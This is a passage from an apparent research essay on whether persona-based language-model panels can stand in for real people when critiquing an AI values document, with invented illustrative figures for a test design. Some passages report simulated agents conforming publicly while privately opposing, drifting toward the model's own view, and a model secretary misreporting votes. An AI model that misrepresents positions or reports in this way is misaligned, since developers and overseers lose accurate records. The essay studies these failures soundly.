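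Most questions gave a numerical scale without saying what the ends meant, and on some of them the model ranked the countries backwards. Labelling the ends in words corrected the order. A simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results, with no language model, gave more accurate national figures than any version of the simulation and ranked the countries about as well.

Wang used two small open models, so larger ones may have more information about each country. But the warning about detail is consistent with the Korean result. Even with a persona as detailed as "a retired nurse in Manila, Catholic, caring for her husband", most of what the model adds may come from the word "Manila".

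Political personas follow their ideology too consistently, so a simulated conservative holds the conservative view on too many subjects. In Park and colleagues' study, the average correlation between people's opinions and their political ideology was 0.26, but it was 0.57 among personas built from demographics. Real conservatives might disagree about the patient clause, with some defending the patient's freedom to choose and others the authority of the family. A panel with one conservative persona would probably present only one of these positions. Claude Opus 5.5 did not lean noticeably to the left or right overall, unlike some of the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested.

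On moral questions, models can agree with people about the facts of a case and still reach a different verdict. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models kidney transplant scenarios from earlier studies. Two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use. In those studies, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without that history. Models did so in 24.7% of their answers, or 9.4% when they reasoned first, and mostly chose at random between the patients.

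Models and people rated patients about equally responsible for their harmful behaviour, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5, so a difference in perceived blame doesn't explain this. But models rated it more unfair to let that behaviour decide who got the kidney, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people.

The models' position is respectable, and the researchers don't say that people are right. But if a draft told an assistant never to weigh a patient's past behaviour, simulated critics might find nothing wrong with it, although many real people would object. The models answered as ordinary study participants, so the experiment can't show whether a religious or conservative persona would have changed their verdicts. The people in the earlier studies were also mostly Western and educated.

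### Models of one real person

A digital twin is a model of one person, built from what that person has told researchers. An agent that speaks for the consenting daughter would be one. Its task is harder than a group persona's, because it has to predict how she differs from other people in her position.

Park and colleagues ran the most favourable test of this. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, and the participants also answered surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 predict each person's answers to held-back questions, excluding any that overlapped with the interview. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

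| What the prediction was based on | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The second row counts against group personas, because knowing someone's demographics made one of the best current models only about one point more accurate than a single guess for everybody. Interviews and surveys improved accuracy much more, and a fifth of the interview worked nearly as well as the whole, with an accuracy of 67.1%. If that holds more widely, a developer could build a reasonable agent for the daughter from a conversation of about 25 minutes.

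The added information also closed between 46% and 64% of the gap between the demographic personas and real people on seven of eight common statistical distortions, such as too little variety and too much political consistency. The exception was that the simulated people behaved too rationally in games played for money. With both sources, Claude's accuracy varied no more across education and income groups than the participants' consistency in repeating their own answers did.

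However, the interviews directly contained the answers to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Accuracy may be much lower on questions the person has never encountered, which would include questions about many clauses in a values document.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested that situation more directly in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions, and mostly ran the twins on GPT-4.1. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared each person's responses with their twin's on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

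The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.746 for personas with only demographic details and 0.629 for random answers. The twins reflected differences between people better than the demographic personas did, but still not well. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographic personas.

Two models can have the same average error but differ in how well they distinguish between people. Suppose one person rates a clause 2 out of 7 and another rates it 4. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is a model that predicts 3 and 5, but only the second correctly predicts who likes the clause more.

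The twins' averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues say this is about as accurate as averaging the answers of ten real people, which a developer could easily do. Using GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1 did not improve the results overall.

The twins' answers were biased in favor of technology. Compared with their human counterparts' answers, they were more accepting of algorithmic hiring and treated targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. A panel of such twins might therefore be too lenient when reviewing a document about how an AI system should behave.

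Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* why a good average can mislead. Shuffling the digital twins' answers at random among the participants would leave the average unchanged, but no twin would still represent its own person. In one experiment, changing how a choice was worded affected people by 0.76 standard deviations and twins by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the effect fairly well. But after removing that effect, the correlation between twins and people was only 0.003. The median correlation across 12 experiments was 0.028.

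These correlations limit how many real participants a twin can replace:

Largest possible saving = (correlation)²

The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26, at which the twins could have reduced the number of participants needed by at most 6.7%. At a correlation of 0.20, the limit is 4%. These limits assume that the number of twins is unlimited and that the researchers already know the correlation. In practice, the twins could not make up for a 10% shortfall in participants.

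Newer models improved more reliably at predicting group averages than at predicting individuals. In a test about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, GPT-5.4 was nearly twice as close to the real group results as GPT-4.1-mini, but its average correlation with individuals rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. A newer Qwen model also got closer to the group results, while its correlation fell slightly. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem in personality tests, where models with a low average error often predicted nearly the same thing they would have predicted for anybody.

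Park and colleagues got clearly better results than these. They used a newer model than Peng and colleagues, and they asked standard questions about religion, politics and family, where an interview about someone's life helps predict their answers. A developer can't tell in advance which clauses of a values document are like those questions. A wrong average matters most to a developer estimating how a population will react. But even if the average over all the carers' agents were exactly right, the daughter's agent could still object to the wrong clauses.

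### Invented life stories

Kang's solution to flattening is to generate the people as well as their answers. A base model receives an open request such as "Tell me about yourself" and writes a life story in the first person. Repeating this produces a large collection of different narrators. The method then matches them to real survey participants by their traits:

Match = P(trait 1) × P(trait 2) × …

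The match between a story and a participant is the product of the probabilities that the story's narrator shares each of the participant's traits. If a participant is a woman over 65 with a degree, and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the match is 0.36. The method can pick the best-matching story for each participant, or give everyone a different story and maximise the total match. The base model then continues from the story and answers the survey as its narrator.

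Kang reports that the answers came closer to Pew's survey results than answers from other kinds of persona did, including for groups that surveys often under-represent. Longer stories, written as interviews and checked for contradictions by a second model, also reproduced how Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility. This is some evidence against misportrayal, because the narrators made their own side's mistakes about the other side.

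This seems to contradict Jang and colleagues, who found that life stories added nothing. But they gave the stories to assistant models, which Kang considers the wrong tool, and the two projects differed in country and questions. A developer is well placed to try Kang's method because it has the base versions of its own models. Base models are bad at following instructions such as "list your objections", but Kang suggests having the base model write several replies and an assistant model choose among them. The assistant model might reject the unusual replies that made the base model worth using.

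Even if the method works perfectly, it can only help with groups. The narrator matched to the daughter shares her age and education, but has no information about her father.

### Whether the faults can be fixed

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept most of these criticisms but regard the faults as solvable. They list five:

- too little variety
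- systematic errors about particular groups
- sycophancy, the tendency to please the user
- answers that look human but come from an inhuman process
- failure in situations unlike those already studied

They point out that most studies had used only a few of the available ways to improve a simulation. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the average effects of 70 US experiments, after adjusting for measurement error. This result doesn't show that GPT-4 could predict how individuals would respond.

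Some evidence now supports several of their remedies. They recommended adding interviews, which closed about half the gap in most of Park and colleagues' measures. They also recommended training on social science data. Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions, and its accuracy reached 75.2%, higher than Claude's. There is less support for their suggestion to have the model predict a person's answer as an expert would, instead of playing the person. Chuyao Wang tried both kinds of prompt with small models, and neither was useful for predicting individuals.

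Anthis and colleagues also argue that making a model fairer can make it a worse simulator. About 90% of the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies are men, so a model that avoids stereotypes by portraying half of them as women would misrepresent the group. Training a model to be agreeable can also make it misrepresent people.

The fifth fault is the hardest to fix for values documents because they often deal with situations no survey has covered. Anthis and colleagues want researchers to keep testing simulations on new questions and improving them. For now, they recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where "surfacing interesting possibilities can be more important than avoiding false positives". Their recommendation is close to the modest view that personas should only suggest objections.

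The best remedies so far also need answers from real people. Imam's method starts from a national survey, and Park and colleagues' method starts from hours of interviews. Park and colleagues' trained model did best of all, but only because other participants had already answered the same questions it had to predict. To use such a model on a new clause, a developer would first have to ask many people what they thought of it.

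## Do simulated critics keep their objections during discussion?

In many designs for simulated review, the critics answer one another, a model revises the draft, and the process repeats until the critics accept it. *AGORA* (Cho and Wu, 2026) describes such a system for planning public transport routes (it is unrelated to the consensus-teaching software of the same name). Eight simulated residents each critique a route plan and give it a vote between 0 and 1. A planning agent then changes the routes. The process ends after eight rounds, or earlier if the average vote is high enough and the plan passes checks on service and fairness.

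Those checks come from calculations about the network, so they can catch a bad plan that the simulated residents like, but there are no equivalent checks for a values document. If the simulated daughter objects to the patient clause in the first round and accepts a new wording in the third, her acceptance alone doesn't show the developer that the new wording answers her objection, because the model may have dropped the objection for reasons unrelated to the wording.

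### Changing sides without hearing anyone

Jang and colleagues also had the Korean personas, which had matched national surveys so poorly, discuss the survey questions in groups of six, with three on each side. Each persona spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything the others had said. It privately chose between the two positions before the discussion and after each round.

Between 35 and 50% of the agents running on GPT-6-sol, the main model, changed sides. On six of the seven questions that could be tested this way, groups that began evenly split ended with a clear majority. To test whether the agents were persuading each other, the researchers reran the discussions with each agent able to see only its own earlier contributions. The groups ended in nearly the same place. On whether environmental protection should come before economic growth, for example, an average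 of 5.7 agents out of six finished on the environmental side in both versions. In five of the six models tested, the average difference between the two versions was less than half an agent per group.

Asking the agents the same question again, without letting them speak, changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers but left the groups close to an even split. Most of the movement therefore seems to come from agents making and rereading their own arguments. The other agents had some influence, mainly on whether to solve environmental problems with penalties or voluntary efforts, the only question that had divided the personas in the survey.

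The number of agents who started on each side often made little difference either. When GPT-6-luna's agents discussed education and childcare, some groups began with all six in favour of improving the school curriculum and ended with all six in favour of expanding childcare support.

Agents rarely changed sides when one extra line in the first speaking prompt restated the position they had chosen in the survey. The share who changed sides fell from 48% to 0% for GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 1–15% for the other five models. The agents apparently kept their positions because they could read what they had already said. In a separate test with GPT-6-sol, hiding an agent's own statements when it answered the survey brought the share back up to 47%, while hiding an ally's statements had no effect.

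A developer can therefore get about half the critics to change sides by leaving out a sentence that has nothing to do with the draft, or almost none by including it. Reading the transcript wouldn't reveal the problem. Two other models scored the discussions on how well the critics gave reasons, showed respect and replied to each other. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as groups in which many did.

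### A simulated rerun of a real panel

In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organisers surveyed the panel before giving it any information, after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day discussion. They released the individual records from the first survey, which let Jang and colleagues build agents from real respondents.

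Each of six models simulated 498 agents, each given a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then discussed the question in 83 groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side. The last column gives the results when agents saw only their own contributions.

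| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

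The models disagreed widely at the start, and only Claude Haiku's agents were close enough to the real panel that the difference could be due to chance. All six simulations ended with a majority for halting, whereas the real panel recommended resuming.

On the real panel, the share of undecided members fell from 35.8% at the start to 3.3% at the end, but the balance of opinion stayed almost the same. When the simulated agents could reserve judgement, between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model, so some models produced far too few undecided agents and others far too many.

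The simulation was also much simpler than the real event. The agents had two paragraphs of material and three rounds of discussion, with no moderators and no experts to question. A more detailed simulation might do better, but a developer who wants a quick review of a clause is more likely to run something like the simple version.

The models might have remembered how the real poll came out, since all six gave the right outcome when asked directly, so Jang and colleagues repeated the test with a fictional plant called Garam. No model came more than two percentage points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away, so memory of the outcome doesn't explain the mismatch. The plant's name evidently does affect the answer, though. After discussion, support for resuming among GPT-6-luna's agents was 45% with the real name and 19% with the fictional one.

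The researchers also tested whether it mattered who made an argument, by showing each agent a statement against its current position and varying only the label. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 93% switched sides when the statement was labelled as their own last contribution, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was labelled as an expert's and 18% when it was labelled as another participant's. In every model, fewer agents switched when the statement was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label.

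People may also discount what strangers tell them, and nobody ran this test on people. On a panel reviewing a draft, though, the simulated son might ignore the daughter's point about nursing because another participant made it, then accept the same point from an unlabelled note by the drafter.

### Agreement at the first opportunity

Simulated critics sometimes have no objections left by the time the discussion can end. For *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms, which are groups of AI agents working together. As in their other experiments, five agents interviewed personas and then argued on their behalf while another model drafted the policy, this time as three to ten short rules. The drafting model could end the discussion once the agents agreed, and it ended all 1,000 in the earliest round allowed.

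The personas rated how well their own group's policy represented them at 4.65 out of 5 on average, and 90% found in it the rule they had most wanted. But they also rated policies from groups they had not been in at 3.97, and 69% found that rule there too, so most of their satisfaction didn't depend on having been represented in the group.

The simulated critics may have agreed quickly partly because of the subject. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required a human to approve some kinds of action, which few people would oppose. No real people did the same task, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed as quickly.

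The format made agreement even easier, because a list of general rules can usually be extended to include what everybody wants. This is a serious problem for reviewing values documents, which contain many general rules. Simulated critics might all approve a clause about considering everyone's wishes "with care" in the first round, even though it doesn't resolve any disagreement.

Anthis and colleagues found more conflict in their later experiments, which used budgets. Every extra percentage point for one priority had to come from another, so an agent could no longer satisfy its persona by adding a sentence. Outcomes varied more, and some could fall far short of a persona's priorities. The personas' priorities probably differed from the start, but the first task never required a choice between them.

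### Drift towards the model's own view

In an early study, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) found that simulated partisans tended to drift towards the model's own opinion. They had a Republican, a Democrat and an agent with no assigned politics debate each other and repeatedly rate their views from 0 to 10. They took the third agent's answers as the model's opinion. When that agent favoured one side, the partisan on the other side tended to give up much of its position. When it favoured neither, both partisans moved towards the middle. The drift occurred even when the third agent was absent from the debate.

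Their main results came from GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete, but the pattern also appears in newer models. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that, in several models, the Republican agent gradually moved towards neutral while the Democrat and the neutral agent stayed roughly where they were.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 on 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 questions about the news. Each agent began with some of the facts and an assigned answer of yes or no. In 59 to 76% of discussions, depending on the model and on who could hear whom, the group's majority after three rounds matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. Chance alone would produce a match about half the time, so the model's own view clearly influenced the outcome but didn't always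 determine it.

If the model that plays the critics has learned to approve of the developer's values, discussion may lead the critics to accept those values. The developer would then mistake their agreement for support for the draft.

### Polite discussions with little disagreement

Objections can also lose their content during discussion. Wan and colleagues found that by the third round, between 22% and 72% of the facts that mattered most to each question no longer appeared in any agent's statements. On news questions, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19% of the important facts when they worked alone for three rounds, compared with 68% in open discussion. The facts that remained were more abstract than those that disappeared.

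For the patient clause, this could mean that the simulated daughter's objection, "I am up three times a night and will lose my job", becomes "the impact on relatives" and then "all relevant considerations". She might still vote against the clause, but its writers would no longer know what to change.

Meanwhile, the conversation can seem good. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) covers 1,980 runs in which groups of five agents answered questions from 12 real citizens' assemblies. The agents held a discussion in 1,320 of these runs, and those discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automatic measure of reasoning, respect and engagement. A human discussion scored 2.98 on the same measure.

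Flechtner also measured whether discussion made the participants' reasons fit their conclusions, using a score called the Deliberative Reason Index:

DRI = 1 − 2 × average |similarity of reasons − similarity of preferences|

For every pair of participants, the index compares how similarly they rate the considerations with how similarly they rank the policies. Suppose the son and daughter's similarity is 0.6 on considerations and 0.2 on policies. The gap is 0.4, so their score is 0.2. If the two similarities were equal, the score would be 1, even if the son and daughter disagreed about everything. People therefore score higher when they understand what they disagree about, whether or not they agree.

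Real assemblies raised this score by about 0.10. Groups of agents raised it by 0.03, even with instructions on how to deliberate well. They did best on practical matters, such as what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. They lowered the score on some contested moral questions, such as a Swedish city's policy on begging, and a values document has more in common with these questions than with the practical ones.

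The agents also disagreed little before discussion began. Their answers were only a third as spread out as those of real assembly members. Using models from several companies in one group raised the spread to only about half the human level. In the transcripts, agents mostly developed different parts of a shared position and rarely defended incompatible positions.

Building personas from real assembly members' answers solved that problem. In a pilot of 60 discussions, the starting spread rose above the human level, but the index did not improve. Real people had moved closer together more on policies than on considerations, while the personas moved closer only on considerations. If this pattern holds more widely, a simulated critic might concede every point the drafter makes and still vote against the clause. The pilot is weak evidence, though, because it covered only three topics and two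 models.

These results are mixed. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave agents the starting answers of real people who had worked in small groups on a logic puzzle, choosing which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Among groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulated groups, or 96% when the model reasoned at length. On a disguised version of the puzzle, the reasoning agents almost always agreed, and 74% of the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

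Some of these agents, unlike Jang and colleagues', strongly influenced each other. Without lengthy reasoning, 31% of groups were in full agreement when agents couldn't see each other's messages, and 87% were when they could. But when Shao repeated the exercise with five classroom groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the agents held on to their opinions more than the students had. Five groups are too few to be conclusive, but a developer can't just correct for too much agreement, because simulated critics may not always agree too much.

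### When the drafter's explanation wins the argument

A critic can also accept a draft because the drafter has argued for it well. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) had models predict what Reddit users thought of DeepSeek, Claude or Llama from 1,821 conversations. They then rewrote the last message from somebody else in the conversation and asked for the prediction again. Paraphrasing the message shifted the average predicted stance by −4%, while adding arguments that might win the user over shifted it by +44.8% and replacing the message with a meme shifted it by +49.3%.

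Changing only the wording had little effect, which is reassuring. But the researchers didn't check whether the real users would have been persuaded, so the models may have been much easier to win over than the people they imitated. If a drafter answers the simulated daughter with a paragraph about how much the company values carers, she may withdraw her objection even though the clause hasn't changed. Real carers who read the published document won't see that paragraph unless the developer publishes it too.

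A developer can check for this with a control group. Some critics would see the revised clause and others would see the old clause reworded, with no explanation for either group. If both groups withdraw their objections equally often, the withdrawals aren't evidence that the revision addressed the objections.

### Ways to keep the objections

The simplest precaution is to collect each critic's objections privately before any discussion and keep that list whatever happens later. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents that privately opposed a policy went along with it in public about 55 to 65% of the time. Their prompt told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so the figure is weak evidence about critics without that instruction. But it shows that such an instruction can easily hide an objection the agent was given at the start.

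Agreement after discussion is also poor evidence that the critics have reached the right answer. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions that had correct answers. By the third round, they all agreed on a wrong answer to 23.9% of these questions. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports that, in medicine, models agreed more often after consulting each other, but their agreement became a worse guide to which answers needed a human's attention. The votes they cast before consulting each other are therefore worth keeping. A disputed clause has no known correct answer to check against, so a developer has even less reason to end a review just because the critics are unanimous.

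Fixing the critics' positions prevents drift, and Jang and colleagues' results suggest that a one-sentence instruction is often enough. Shao's agents also agreed less often when told to stay in their role, though reminding them of their original answer every turn brought no further improvement. Fixed positions are useful for finding objections and defending them against weak replies, but a critic that can't change sides can't show the developer whether a revision works. To judge a revision, the developer could give a new run of the model the original objection and the wording before and after the change, and ask which words, if any, answer the objection.

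It is better to preserve the content of an objection than just the vote. Wan and colleagues found that telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions from converging but did little to preserve the facts behind them. They suggest a shared record of evidence and caveats that agents can see throughout the discussion. For the patient clause, the record would include the daughter's three nightly wakings and her job, in those words.

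Critics are less likely to agree too easily if they have to make trade-offs. A developer could ask each critic to divide 100 points among the patient's choice, the family's role, the carer's workload and the doctor's advice. It could also ask what the assistant should do if the mother refuses treatment and the son objects. Critics who had all approved the vague clause about considering everyone's wishes would probably give different answers.

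Trade-offs can also create conflicts that real families would avoid. The son and daughter might agree to pay for a night nurse, but dividing points would not reveal that. The critics should therefore be free to reject the choice or say they are undecided, as a third of the Shin-Kori panel was at first.

Whatever format the developer uses, the final text shouldn't be the only record. In Ricaud and Galushko's simulated assemblies, the lone opponent could never defeat a provision under majority rule, so its opposition was visible only in the clause-by-clause votes. Those votes also showed that two of the six model families failed to play the opponent at all, because their opponent voted for every provision. Discussion didn't cause this, since the opponent's proposals were already cooperative before the debate began.

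*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists 153 cases in which agents appeared to agree although a conflict was unresolved. A record of each critic's vote and reasons would help the writers notice such cases. They shouldn't leave the record to another model, because the supposedly neutral secretary in Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies misreported some votes. Ordinary software can count the votes and store each objection in the critic's original words.

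## How to test a simulated panel against real people

Most of the evidence on simulated critics comes from regulations, opinion surveys and debates about other subjects. To find out whether a panel is good enough for a particular values document, a developer would have to collect objections to that document from the people it affects and compare them with the panel's. The illustrative design below does this for the patient clause. Its numbers are invented, but most of its methods come from published studies.

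### The design

1. The developer writes down what the panel is for and what result would be good enough. Suppose the job is to find objections to the patient clause that its writers have missed.
2. The developer recruits 50 people from each of four groups: patients, relatives in families that make medical decisions together, nurses and doctors, and family carers. It pays for someone to cover for the carers, since otherwise the busiest of them will stay away. It then splits each group at random into a reference sample of 25 and a comparison sample of 25.
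3. Interviewers show everyone the same unpublished draft and ask for up to three objections.
4. A separate team, which can't see those answers, runs 25 simulated critics for each group with the same draft and the same question. It also has the model produce the same number of objections without personas.
5. Other members of each group judge which objections make the same point and how serious each one is. They don't know which came from a model.
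6. Someone outside the company scores each group separately, since Luo and colleagues' conditions for policy simulations include independent validation.

Wu and Bodhwani propose a similar benchmark. Researchers would ask several well-sampled groups the same contested question and record which views each group considers relevant or defensible. A stereotyped view would receive no credit unless real members of the group supported it.

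### Judging matches and severity

The closest model for the judging is a study of scientific peer review. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two criticisms matched only if they were about the same part of the paper and the same problem with it. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same part of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but matched only 46% of the human criticisms on both counts.

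Severity is harder to judge. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. So several carers should rate each of the carers' objections, and the developer should report how much their ratings differed.

The judges should also rate the panel's objections that no real person raised, because precision would count all of them as failures, even the correct ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct.

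A full comparison can involve more pairs of objections than people have time to read. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs after checking it on 164 pairs labelled by hand. It caught 87.1% of the real matches and wrongly reported a match in 3.2% of the other pairs. When real matches are rare, even a small rate of false matches can add up, so the researchers applied a standard correction:

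True share = (reported share − false-match rate) / (catch rate − false-match rate)

If such a judge reported matches in 6% of pairs, the true figure would be (0.06 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032), or about 3.3%. Just over half the reported matches would be wrong. The correction assumes the judge's error rates are the same on the new pairs as on the hand-labelled ones. They might differ if, for example, some carers write in non-standard English, so the hand-labelled pairs should come from every group.

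### What to compare the panel with

A recall score is hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree with each other. In the peer-review study, one AI reviewer made 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as the 26% made by another human reviewer. Those reviewers were experts reading scientific papers. Patients reading a short clause may agree with each other more, and the comparison sample would show how much more.

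Yang and colleagues express this comparison as a ratio:

Relative coverage = model's coverage / coverage by an equally large human sample

The ratio depends on what counts as a match. When people and models suggested uses for everyday objects, the ratio rose from 0.21 to 0.60 as the researchers loosened their definition of a match, but it never reached 1. A developer should therefore report the ratio under both a strict and a lenient definition.

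The runs without personas show whether the personas contribute anything. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) made this comparison with two open models and more than 70,000 answers from the US part of the World Values Survey. Personas brought no clear overall improvement. They changed little on most questions but introduced large errors on a few questions and for underrepresented groups. A developer should therefore compare the results group by group.

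### Recall for each group

Suppose the reference samples raise 80 different objections. If two groups raise the same objection, it goes on both groups' lists. The table shows how many of these objections the others also raised.

| Group | Objections | Simulated panel | Model without personas | Comparison sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 25 | 21 (84%) | 19 (76%) | 21 (84%) |
| Relatives who decide together | 20 | 15 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 16 (80%) |
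| Nurses and doctors | 20 | 17 (85%) | 17 (85%) | 16 (80%) |
| Family carers | 15 | 3 (20%) | 4 (27%) | 9 (60%) |
| All | 80 | 56 (70%) | 52 (65%) | 62 (78%) |

Overall, the panel looks nearly as good as real people, with a relative coverage of 0.90. But it found only three of the carers' 15 objections, a third as many as other carers found. Carers contribute fewer than a fifth of the objections, so their result has little effect on the average. A developer who saw only the bottom row might decide it no longer needed to consult anyone, including the daughter.

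The personas helped with patients and with relatives who decide together, but not with nurses and doctors or with carers. The plain model found one more of the carers' objections than the panel did, but that difference could easily be chance.

This recall calculation assumes that the judges matched the objections correctly and that every objection matters equally. The developer should therefore repeat it using only the objections each group called severe, and should also report the uncertainty. With 15 objections, a recall of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 45%, and even that range assumes the 15 are a random sample of what carers might say. This is enough evidence to show that the panel does worse for carers than its average suggests, but barely enough to show that it does worse than other carers, so the developer should recruit more carers.

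### How many independent critics the panel contains

The panel has 100 critics, but if they tend to make the same mistakes, counting their votes gives much less information than 100 independent votes would. A formula from survey statistics estimates how much less:

Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of critics and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0.3, the 100 critics count as 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3, independent critics. Ten critics would count as about 2.7, and no number of critics could count as more than 1 / 0.3, or about 3.33. If 80 of the 100 accept the patient clause, the developer has about as much evidence as three independent critics would provide.

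The formula assumes that the developer takes a simple average of the votes and that each critic's errors vary by about the same amount. It does not show whether the critics are right on average.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes nine models from seven families provided when deciding whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes counted as about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The estimate assumed that every pair of models was about equally correlated, but a method without that assumption gave nearly the same answer. By a rougher estimate, samples of ten human answers counted as between four and six independent ones.

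Rewording the prompt hardly changed the result, and asking the models to reason first made them slightly more alike. Kohli didn't test whether personas would do better, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives little reason to expect that they would. It covers 14,000 simulated people, each based on a participant in the European Social Survey. Their answers to 15 questions varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the real participants. Real people's answers also vary in ways their recorded characteristics don't explain, and running the same personas again produced only 12% as much variation of this kind.

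Using models from several companies may help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's study, the difference was much smaller, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families.

To measure *r*, a developer needs many clauses on which both the critics and real members of their groups have voted, so that it can check whether the critics depart from their groups' majorities on the same clauses. Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200 items. A long values document could supply that many, but collecting people's votes on them would add a lot to the cost.

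The effective number also depends on what the developer wants to know. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports that 32 models counted as about two on Kohli's measure, but as 2.3 to 3.8 people when judged by how closely they reproduced the spread of human answers. When the researchers measured only how varied the models' errors were, the figure was 4.2 to 6.5. They also took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two that duplicated others with less accurate models. This raised the measure of variety by about 25 to 56% without losing accuracy. So a developer should choose models for a panel based on how varied their errors are as well as how accurate they are.

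The figure of 3.3 therefore applies to counting votes, not to finding objections. A critic who usually agrees with the others is still worth having if it raises one new objection, so the developer can count how many new objections each extra critic adds. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) did this for reviews submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that a paper's third review added an average of 6.12 new problems in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027. The developer could make the same count for the panel and for the real people, and stop adding critics when new ones add almost no new objections.

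### Objections that nobody has raised yet

Recall compares the panel with what 25 people in each group happened to say, and other people might have said something else. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a version of their estimate, which for this test would be:

Chance that the next mention is new ≈ objections raised only once / all mentions

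Suppose the people in the reference samples mentioned objections 200 times in total, and 30 of those mentions were of objections that only one person raised. Then about 30 / 200, or 15%, of further mentions would be of objections that nobody in the samples had raised.

The estimate assumes that each mention is an independent draw from the same source. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) compares this to drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back. Interviews fit this only roughly, because a person who gives three objections won't give the same one three times, and carers from the same support group may have discussed the clause beforehand. The estimate also doesn't cover groups that the developer didn't recruit.

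Even if the assumptions hold, 200 mentions are too few for a precise estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.62/*n*. For 200 mentions, this gives a typical error of up to about 5.6 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 10% or 20%.

The average can again hide a difference between carers and everyone else. If carers made 40 of the 200 mentions, and ten of the 30 items mentioned only once came from them, the estimate would be 25% for carers and 12.5% for everyone else. The carers' list would be less complete, so the panel's recall for carers would also be less reliable.

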